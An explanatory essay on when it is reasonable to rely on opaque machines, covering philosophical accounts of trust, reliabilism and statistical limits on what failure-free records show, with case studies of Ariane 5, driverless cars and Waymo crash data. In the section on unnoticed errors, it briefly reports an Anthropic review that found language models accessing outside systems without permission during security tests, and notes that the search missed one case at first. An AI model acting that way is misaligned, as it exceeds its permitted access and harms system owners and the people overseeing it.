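# Trust in automated systems: when it is reasonable to rely on a machine you cannot fully inspect

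## What it means to rely on a machine you cannot inspect

The study of trust in automated systems is about how people rely on machines, from calculators and autopilots to driverless cars and language models (programs that produce answers in ordinary prose). Most users have never inspected the machines they rely on and could not if they tried, so the central question is when and why it is reasonable to rely on them.

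Suppose software reads a patient's chest scan and finds no tumour, and the hospital writes to tell her that the scan is clear. She has never seen the program's code, could not follow it if she had, and cannot look inside her chest to check the result. She still has to decide whether to accept it or push for another test. The radiologist who signed the letter can look at the image herself, but she does not know how the program reached its result either. Two possible reasons to rely on the program are its past results and somebody's assurance that it works. How strong either reason is depends on what "reliable", "trust" and "reasonable" mean, and philosophers dispute the last two.

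### Reliability

A system's reliability is the probability that it gives a correct or safe result in stated conditions of use. The same program can be much more reliable in some conditions than in others. Suppose that a worthless program reports "clear" for every image, and that 1 in 100 people who come for routine screening has a tumour. In routine screening, the program is right 99 times in 100. If 30 in 100 patients referred because of symptoms have a tumour, it is right 70 times in 100 among them. Among people who do have a tumour, it is never right. A patient can therefore learn little from the claim "99% accurate" until she knows which task and which people it covers. She can learn even less from a single correct output, since even the worthless program is right about every healthy patient.

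Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, makes a related distinction between capability, whether a system can do a task at all, and reliability, whether one can count on it to do so across varied circumstances. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, illustrates the difference. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, but Durán (2025) recounts in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that nobody had adequately checked that software against the new rocket's different flight dynamics. The program tried to store a value for horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, but the value exceeded that format's maximum of 32,767. Within about 37 seconds of launch, the rocket had swung off course, begun to break up under the strain and destroyed itself.

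### Opacity

Many writers on opaque systems start from a definition in the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the steps that matter to whether the output is correct, though Humphreys lets the details vary with the kind of process. A process is essentially opaque, which is a stronger condition, if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. Humphreys places most computer simulations in this second class because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to follow in practice.

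"Could not" here refers to a practical barrier of speed and human limits, not a logical one. In an earlier book, which Durán quotes, Humphreys granted that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. The barrier is still firm, because nobody can wait for the slow version.

The definition of opacity is also broad. Hardly anyone knows every relevant step inside a pocket calculator, so calculators are opaque to nearly all their users. If opacity alone made reliance unreasonable, very little use of machinery would be reasonable. It seems better to treat opacity as a fact about the user's position. She cannot justify her reliance by inspecting the process, so she needs other grounds for it.

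A patient may be unable to inspect a machine for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), a paper on machine learning (programs that derive their rules from data), distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, as when a company withholds its code; the user's lack of technical skill; and the scale of the system, which may have so many interacting parts that even its builders cannot trace a result through them. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post on the blog digressionsimpressions, treats opacity from scale as a variant of Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity, and notes that a sensible policy depends on where the opacity comes from. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, but the patient still could not read it. A hired specialist could read it for her, but would still face the problem of scale.

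Whether a machine is opaque therefore depends on who is trying to understand it. The patient faces all three obstacles. An engineer at the manufacturer has the code and the skill, so she faces only the obstacle of scale. But she may not know how this hospital has set up its scanner, which also affects whether the result is right. The hospital's technician does know, so each of them has a partial view that the patient lacks.

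### Reliance and trust

Relying on a system means acting or forming beliefs based on its output. If the patient goes home because of the letter, she relies on the program, even if she is nervous. Trust is reliance plus a further attitude towards the thing relied on. Philosophers disagree about what that attitude is, and whether a machine is the kind of thing one can trust depends on the answer.

Most of the modern discussion goes back to 1986, when Annette Baier proposed in *Trust and Antitrust* that trusting someone means relying on their good will towards you, rather than on their habits, fear or self-interest. After a poisoning scare, for example, shoppers may stop trusting the people around them but still rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. The difference between trust and other reliance shows when someone lets us down. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a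 clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had never relied on his good will. For Baier, trust also means accepting that another person could harm you while not expecting them to.

On this account, nobody can trust a program that reads medical scans. The program has no good or ill will toward the patient, so she can only rely on it, and if it fails she can be disappointed but not betrayed. The manufacturer could betray her, for instance by hiding a fault it knew about. To rely on the program, she needs evidence of how it performs, but to trust the manufacturer she also needs some idea of its motives.

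Trust may not require good will. Onora O'Neill has objected that one can trust a doctor for their professionalism alone. Later accounts have other requirements. Karen Jones requires that the trusted person respond to being counted on, and Katherine Hawley that they have made a commitment. A machine does neither, so it does not qualify for trust on these accounts either. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner describes a less demanding everyday sense of trust, which he calls predictive. In this sense, to trust that the car will start is to rely on its starting and to believe that it will. This kind of trust, too, can be disappointed but not betrayed.

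Some philosophers think the standard picture is incomplete. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people do trust inanimate objects. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen gives the fullest account of how they might do so. On this view, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. This attitude consists of a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will do the job, and a further disposition to deflect questions about whether to accept this.

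Climbing ropes are Nguyen's main example. A novice halfway up a wall relies on the rope for her life and may have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use, yet she keeps worrying about it. An experienced climber thinks about the climb, not the rope. Both have good reasons to rely on the rope, but only the experienced climber trusts it. Trust can also be lost while reliance continues. After a head-on collision, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions, but could no longer stop questioning them.

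Nguyen argues that people can feel betrayed by an object because they build some objects into their own thinking and acting, and react to their failure much as they would to a failing memory. A collapsed bookshelf is annoying, but people react more sharply when a car's steering suddenly gives out. Sanford Goldberg replies that the resentment is really aimed at the designers. Nguyen counters with the example of a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope. The climber cares about what has happened to that rope over the years, and the manufacturer's good intentions are not enough to establish that. Nguyen's response seems right about the decision to rely, but it leaves open whether "betrayal" is more than a figure of speech.

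The unquestioning attitude matters for machines even if one would rather not call it trust. A radiologist who re-reads every image that a program has cleared relies on it only a little. When she stops re-reading, she saves a great deal of time but loses her main chance of catching its mistakes. Nguyen accepts that removing checks creates both the efficiency and the vulnerability. The worry is greater with software, because a supplier can change it after the user has stopped checking. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they adopt this attitude towards new technology too quickly. Baier's account is about the people behind the machine, while Nguyen's is about the point when a user stops checking. The two are compatible, and Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, not the only one.

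### Reliable processes and good reasons

Whether reliance is reasonable is partly a question about belief, since the patient who goes home believes that her scan is clear. One of epistemologists' two leading ideas about what justifies a belief is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that the threshold is vague, presumably well above one half and short of certainty, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also need not know that the process is reliable. For example, eyesight justifies a child's beliefs about the furniture before the child has any view about whether eyesight is reliable.

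The main rival to reliabilism is evidentialism, which holds that a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it. Beddor (2026) explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that most evidentialists have also required the evidence to be available to the believer's own mind. Whether a process is reliable is usually not available in this way, because it depends on what the world is like. For evidentialists, then, even a reliable program does not justify a user in believing its output unless the user has reasons to think the output is right. If the program is opaque, those will mostly be reasons to think it is reliable.

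An example from Laurence BonJour separates reliability from justification. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, yet BonJour judged that Norman is not justified in holding it, and many readers agree.

Suppose a woman buys a second-hand phone and finds an app on it that classifies photographs of moles. She does not know who made it or whether anyone has tested it. She photographs a mole, the app labels it "benign", and she cancels her appointment with the dermatologist. The app happens to be right 99 times in 100 on moles like hers. She was still unreasonable to rely on it, because she would have done the same with a worthless app.

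One reliabilist reply is that people judge beliefs by mental lists of approved and disapproved processes, and an unknown power resembles something on the disapproved list. That may explain the verdict on Norman, but it does not show whether the verdict is correct. A better reply, for the mole app at least, is to ask which process produced the user's belief. The process is reliable if described as "believing this app about moles" but unreliable if described as "believing whatever an unfamiliar app prints". Reliabilists have no agreed rule for choosing between such descriptions, a difficulty known as the generality problem. The three accuracy figures for the worthless scan program raise a similar problem. But if the way a person picks her machines counts as part of the process, the two views largely agree about ordinary users. Someone who looks at test results before adopting an app has a fairly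 dependable way of choosing apps, and also has reasons to trust the one she chooses.

Reliance can also be reasonable when the machine is unreliable. Suppose a radiologist has read good trials of a program and checked it against her own readings for a year, and then a botched update makes it unreliable overnight. The next morning, before anyone could have noticed, her reliance is still reasonable by any ordinary standard, though it has become dangerous. A strict reliabilist has to say that her new beliefs are unjustified. So a judgement that someone relied reasonably is mostly about her reasons and does not guarantee that the machine was working. Beddor is cautiously optimistic about theories that combine reliability with evidence, and machines seem a good case for such a theory. Durán defends computational reliabilism, a version of reliabilism made for algorithms. Whether a machine can give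 testimony, as a person does, is a further dispute.

Users of generative AI can also accept accurate outputs without good grounds. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that one user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence for it, and another because something in the interface encourages deference. A study that counts only how often people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones will give both users the same score.

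### Defeaters

New information can also remove or weaken a person's justification for a belief. Such information is called a defeater. Suppose the radiologist has good grounds for accepting a "clear" result. A biopsy that finds cancer rebuts the result, because it is evidence that the result is false. If she instead learns that the hospital has switched to a scanner on which nobody has tested the program, that undercuts the result. The result may well be true, but she has lost her reason for believing it. A later report that the program does equally well on the new scanner would restore that reason.

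A single bad error is a harder case. Durán imagines a face-recognition program, used by police forensic experts, that identifies the wrong person as a suspect after a long and nearly flawless history. If that is one mistake in 10,000 uses, the observed success rate is still 99.99%, so someone who judges reliability by frequency has no reason to stop calling the program reliable. Humphreys argued in 2020 that an egregious error can be grounds for withdrawing that judgement, even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán defends reliabilism by tracing such errors to an indicator of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For Ariane 5, formal verification of the reused module (a mathematical check of the code) would have caught the overflow.

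A single grave error barely changes the program's overall error rate, but it may reveal a fault that similar inputs will trigger again. The user then has a defeater, a reason not to rely on the program, for inputs of that kind. The severity of the harm affects how reliable the program should be before the police use it, but does not by itself make the program less reliable.

Defeaters also create a problem for trust in Nguyen's sense, because the unquestioning attitude gives way only to evidence significantly stronger than would ordinarily count against the belief. A radiologist who trusts the program in this way may well stop trusting it after a misdiagnosis. She is less likely to stop because of a one-line notice about a new scanner, even though the notice arrives earlier and is just as good a reason to start checking again.

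## What a record of past performance can show

The most obvious reason to rely on a machine one cannot inspect is that it has worked so far. The strength of this reason depends on how long the record is and how rare failures must be for the machine to be acceptable. Statistical theory gives fairly exact answers if past conditions represent future ones and nobody changes the system. In practice, conditions and software do change, so these answers are a best case.

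### The rule of three

Suppose a program has handled n cases without a failure, and each case is an independent trial with the same unknown failure probability, p. The chance of getting through one case is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be surprising. Statisticians conventionally set the limit at the value of p for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

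(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The bound is 1% after 300 failure-free trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

The 95% means that if p were above 3/n, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. This is different from saying that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, which would require a prior. A clean record also doesn't show that p is close to zero, since a program that fails once in 300 cases on average still has a 37% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure.

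It also matters which trials one counts. A program that reads chest scans can miss a tumour only in a patient who has one. If 1 in 100 people screened has a tumour, 300 patients screened without a miss include only about three relevant trials, and the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of missing a tumour is 63%. To lower that bound to 1%, the hospital needs about 300 patients with tumours, or 30,000 patients in all, and has to find out later which of them had tumours. If the program misses one tumour, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of patients with tumours, and the hospital needs over 50% more of these patients to reach the same bound.

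### Running without failure

Aircraft control software runs continuously, so it is more natural to measure its record in hours than in cases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the probability an observer can assign to such a program running for a further time t without failing, given that it has already run for a time t₀ without failing. This probability is closer to what a user needs to know than a bound on the failure rate.

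If failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour, regardless of how long the program has already run, the time to the next failure has an exponential distribution. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ.

The observer does not know λ but has a prior opinion about it, which Littlewood and Strigini express as a gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) × e^(−*b*λ), and its mean is *a*/*b*. Very roughly, the observer starts out as if they had already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. The gamma family is convenient because, with this kind of data, a gamma prior always leads to a gamma posterior.

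We then apply Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior by the probability of what happened. The probability of no failures in t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀), so the product is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b + t₀)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with b + t₀ in place of b. The expected failure rate has fallen from a/b to a/(b + t₀). If the program had failed x times, a would also have become a + x.

The last step is to average the survival chance e^(−λt) over this posterior. The result is the reliability function, the probability of a further t hours without failure:

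R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

What if the observer has no prior knowledge at all? An obvious way to represent ignorance is to make a and b vanishingly small. That works if there are some failures to learn from, but after a clean record it leaves a "distribution" whose total probability is infinite. Littlewood and Strigini instead give every value of λ equal weight beforehand, which amounts to setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes very simple:

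R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running for the same time again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours and a 1 in 11 chance of running for another 10,000. An observer can be 95% sure of only about 53 more hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since few people think that a finished program is as likely to fail a thousand times an hour as once a year. Even so, it gives a 95% upper limit on λ of 3/t₀, the same as the rule of three. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches for driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* and found that the mileages they require differ by exactly one mile. A strong prior would change the result more, but then most of the confidence would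 come from the prior and not from the record. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who concludes from 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. That observer must have believed almost the same before the test began.

### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target for this kind of system comes from civil aviation, which requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. The requirement as written excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable because engineers quantify every other risk. The target is not too strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

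An observer must see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more, according to the formula for prior ignorance. A single copy of the system would take about 114,000 years to run that long. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. The 10% figure implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in its whole 30-year life. Even if it did so without failure, the formula would give only a 1 in 11 chance of a billion more failure-free hours.

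The system might well meet the target, but nobody could learn this from its record until long after they had to decide whether to fly in it. Better statistical methods will not help much, because there is too little evidence.

Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought the basic message still held, and noted that some requirements had become harder to verify. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand. The one proposed for a newer British reactor design needed 10⁻⁹, which by the rule of three would take three billion demands without a failure to support. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more demands than before, but the main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the software that marks each response right or wrong is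 correct. The strongest claim anyone can support depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, so Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their work, that no one can ever support a claim stronger than about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

### Diminishing returns from debugging

Most programs fail in testing, and programmers then fix the faults. Such a record of steady improvement may not support a much stronger claim than a flat one, because the testing time needed can grow faster than reliability does. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from tests of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and a statistical model put the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. After the 130th failure, the running time was 74,364 units and the estimated mean was 1,054. The testers had run the program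 almost twelve times as long for less than a fourfold improvement. Total running time rose from 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure to about 70 times.

The same pattern appeared consistently in other programs, because some faults cause failures often and others very seldom. Programmers tend to find and remove the frequent ones early. The faults that remain take longer to find, and removing any one of them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If the failures from just one such fault were catastrophic, they would still occur at more than twenty times the rate the aviation target allows.

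Repairs can also add faults. An observer who has only the record to go on can be confident that a fix has done no harm only after the repaired program has run for a long time without failure, so the formula above applies again. For some large systems, reliability eventually levels off because the next fix is as likely to make the program worse as better.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

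Driverless cars are a good test of this, because people have calculated how long the record would need to be and then watched it grow. By 2015 Google's project, later the company Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles would be enough.

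Their benchmark was the death rate on American roads in 2013, when 32,719 people died, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. They treated each mile as a trial. If a car's reliability R is its probability of completing a mile without a fatal failure, then n clean miles give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ that the car is at least that reliable. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n comes to 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure if you divide 3 by the death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death.

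The calculation assumes that the probability of a fatal failure is the same in every mile and that the outcome of one mile does not affect the outcome of another. Zhao and colleagues call this a simplification, since developers keep updating the cars and road conditions vary, but accept it as a workable first approximation. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who defends the conclusion as right if accident-free driving is the only evidence one uses.

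The arithmetic still holds, but the assumption that a fleet is too small to drive enough miles is out of date. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026, and its total three months later was 271.3 million. At that pace, the company covers Google's 1.3 million miles in under three days. But Kalra and Paddock were right that developers could not drive enough miles before releasing the cars to the public, and this mattered more than fleet size. Waymo built up most of its record while running a public taxi service, so passengers and other road users were exposed to whatever risk there was while the evidence was being collected.

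### Frequent events and rare ones

The same fleet's record can be long enough for one purpose and too short for another. Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for three kinds of event, each time using American human drivers as the benchmark.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to estimate that rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
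| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The precision of an estimated crash or death rate depends on the number of events, not the number of miles driven. If x events occur, chance variation in the count is roughly the square root of x, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√x. Estimating a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)² events, or about 96, whether the events are dented bumpers or deaths. Human drivers have 96 reported crashes in about 51 million miles and 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles.

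The safer a machine is, the longer it takes to measure how safe it is, but large improvements over human drivers are much easier to detect than small ones. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths, and 215 billion for a 5% reduction. If the true death rate were 80% below the human one, an exact version of the same calculation gives a little under 600 million miles, which a large taxi fleet can drive.

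### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Driverless cars have now had enough crashes, though not enough deaths, for a useful comparison with human drivers. The most careful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind that people report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

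Most of the work went into making the two numbers comparable. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report over half of their crashes and about a third of those that injure someone. Comparing all company reports with police records would therefore make the driverless cars look much worse than they are.

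The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all companies and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They removed about a quarter of these because the incident did not happen on a public road, was not really a crash, or occurred while a human was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They could not rely on repair costs, because a light knock can break an expensive sensor. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag went off, but not merely because someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any remaining disputes. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 "maybe", and counted both groups, which makes the driverless cars look less safe. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those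 happened with no human driver.

The result depends heavily on this screening. Before the last step, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents, or about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate for police-reported crashes. But Waymo's final rate would match the human rate only if about 139 of the 308 incidents rejected in that step had been rejected wrongly. That seems unlikely, because the reports mention police involvement in only 16% of the cases judged not reportable, compared with 68% of those judged reportable.

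The difference between Waymo and human drivers varied a good deal from city to city.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
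| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's figure for Austin means almost nothing because it rests on two crashes. One fewer would have put Waymo at about half the human rate. By the standard calculation for rare events, two crashes in that distance are compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it now reports an injury crash rate there 84% below the human rate.

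The other differences are partly due to the benchmarks. A crash is reportable in Arizona from $300 of damage, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000, which may raise the human rate in Phoenix. In the San Francisco area, the human figures include Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Waymo weights its own human benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Its human rate for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues report 1.27 for the wider area. The allowance for unreported injuries explains only a factor of about 1.5. As a result, San Francisco shows the smallest reduction in injury crashes of the four cities in the IIHS study, at 76%, and the largest of the five in Waymo's data, at 90%. The two analyses also cover different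 periods, but data from more miles will not settle which benchmark is fairer.

The reduction is large on both benchmarks. It is less clear how much of the drop in injuries reflects better driving, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a car can beat the human average without being safe, since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

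### Crashes without mileage

A passenger choosing between driverless taxi companies cannot make the same comparison for most of them. Companies must report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the IIHS study took the figures from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Other companies publish little or nothing. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, and 10 for Zoox, another developer. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate these companies' crash rates without knowing their mileage.

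Waymo's published mileage data are incomplete too. They cover only miles with no human in the driver's seat, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from the 25 police-reportable crashes its cars had under human supervision. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised operation. They also doubt that researchers can keep reading crash descriptions one by one as fleets grow.

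### What Waymo's mileage shows about deaths

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the IIHS study covered, but this is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile.) At that rate, Waymo would have been expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes, and a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

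The record is now more than five times as long. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo's 271.3 million miles alone do not show that it has nearly passed.

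How far the mileage settles the question depends on how many fatal crashes Waymo's cars have had. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about six in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had none, the chance of doing that well by luck would be about 1 in 400, and with one it would still be under 2%. With two it would be about 6%, and with three about 15%, both above the usual 5% threshold. Any fatal crashes should be among the three or so in Waymo's combined category, unless the company is still waiting for a police report. Outside researchers can check this in the federal crash reports, which record whether anyone died.

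## Why a good record may not predict the next use

The limits in the previous section hold only if somebody notices every failure, future cases resemble past ones, nobody changes the system, and it behaves the same in ordinary use as in testing. Any of these assumptions can fail while the record still looks excellent. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the larger record has the same flaw.

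### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose a program gives 10,000 answers and 200 are wrong, an error rate of 2%. If its users notice only half the errors, they count 100, and the error rate appears to be 1%. In general, if p is the true error rate and users notice a share d of the errors, the apparent rate is d × p.

A clean record may also contain errors that users didn't notice. After n answers without a noticed error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n on the rate of errors that users notice. If users notice a fraction d of all errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is 3/(dn). For 3,000 answers, that limit is 0.1% if users notice every error, 0.2% if they notice half, and 10% if they notice 1 in 100. If users get no feedback, d is zero and the record sets no limit.

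Users seldom know what share of a program's errors they notice, and that share varies with the kind of error. People notice an absurd answer more easily than a plausible wrong one, so a change that makes a program's errors more plausible can lower its apparent error rate without making it more accurate. People may also notice that something has gone wrong but blame the wrong cause, as when the British Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over shortfalls that its Horizon accounting system had produced.

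People often check only some of a system's outputs. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a tumour. It flags 80 of those 100, along with 500 healthy people. Doctors examine everyone it flags and send the other 9,420 home. The hospital's files show 80 tumours found, 500 false alarms and no misses, although the program missed one tumour in five. The hospital will learn of a miss only if the patient falls ill and somebody connects the illness with the old scan.

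The hospital could correct this by re-examining a random sample of the people it sent home, but the sample would have to be large. Only 20 of the 9,420 have a tumour, so a random sample of 300 has a slightly better than even chance of including none of them.

Even a developer with extensive logs can miss failures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which a model got into outside systems without permission, and reported three in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about how many unknown cases the wider search would catch, because a search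 that catches only half of such cases still has a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four.

### Failures of an unknown type

A record can include every failure and still leave out details that matter. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem for a safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

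Salako and Muhammad used conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, not a complete prior. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict design target. The assessor then calculates the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can make a large difference after one failure. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure may need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to be 95% confident again. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed would conclude that roughly a thousandth of that number was enough.

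This happens because almost all of a good monitor's failures might be of one kind. If a good monitor hardly ever gives false alarms, a single false alarm is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. The assessor with the vaguer log cannot draw that conclusion, and so regains confidence too soon. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never gives false alarms, no number of later successes is enough to justify renewed confidence.

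These are worst-case results, and the targets in the example are illustrative, not estimates for real cars. An assessor who knows there were two failures, but not their types, can allow for this by doing the calculation for two false alarms, for two misses and for one of each, and using the lowest answer.

### When there is no correct answer to compare with

Counting errors requires knowing what the right output would have been, which is hard even for the driverless car. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually by simulation, so the error count is only as accurate as the simulation.

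Some questions may have no agreed answer, such as when a manager asks a language model which of two suppliers to use. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing whether the model keeps its recommendation when the question changes. They ask the same question several times, then reorder the options or reword the question without changing its meaning. If the preferred option changes, they treat the recommendation as having no support. If it stays the same, they add realistic details to the situation, then move to broader or related situations. They rate a recommendation higher the more of these changes it remains the same under.

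In a test on 100 choices between two options, people agreed more with one another about the choices on which a model's recommendation was more stable. This held for all seven models and was statistically significant for six. If a model changes its recommendation when someone swaps the order of the options, that is a good reason not to rely on that recommendation. But a model that keeps the same answer may be consistently wrong, and the worthless program that reports "clear" for every scan would pass every one of these tests.

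### Which past cases count

Even with a complete and accurate record, a user has to decide which part of it applies to the current case. Suppose a program has caught all of the last 3,000 tumours in its scans, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on its chance of missing one. Only 30 of those tumours were in scans from an older type of scanner, the same type used for the current patient. If the user counts only those 30, the limit is about 10%.

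The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of failure may be different in each. For example, a patient may be a 52-year-old woman who smokes and was scanned on an older machine. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but it does not always give an answer, because "smokers" and "people scanned on the older machine" overlap and neither class is narrower than the other. A class defined by every fact about the patient would contain only her, so it would have no record to use.

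To choose which past cases to judge the next use by, a user needs some idea of which features affect the result, and the record may contain too few cases to show this. An engineer might know that an older scanner produces grainier images and that a patient's age does not affect the program's results. The user of an opaque system usually does not know such things, so opacity makes the record harder to use as well as preventing inspection.

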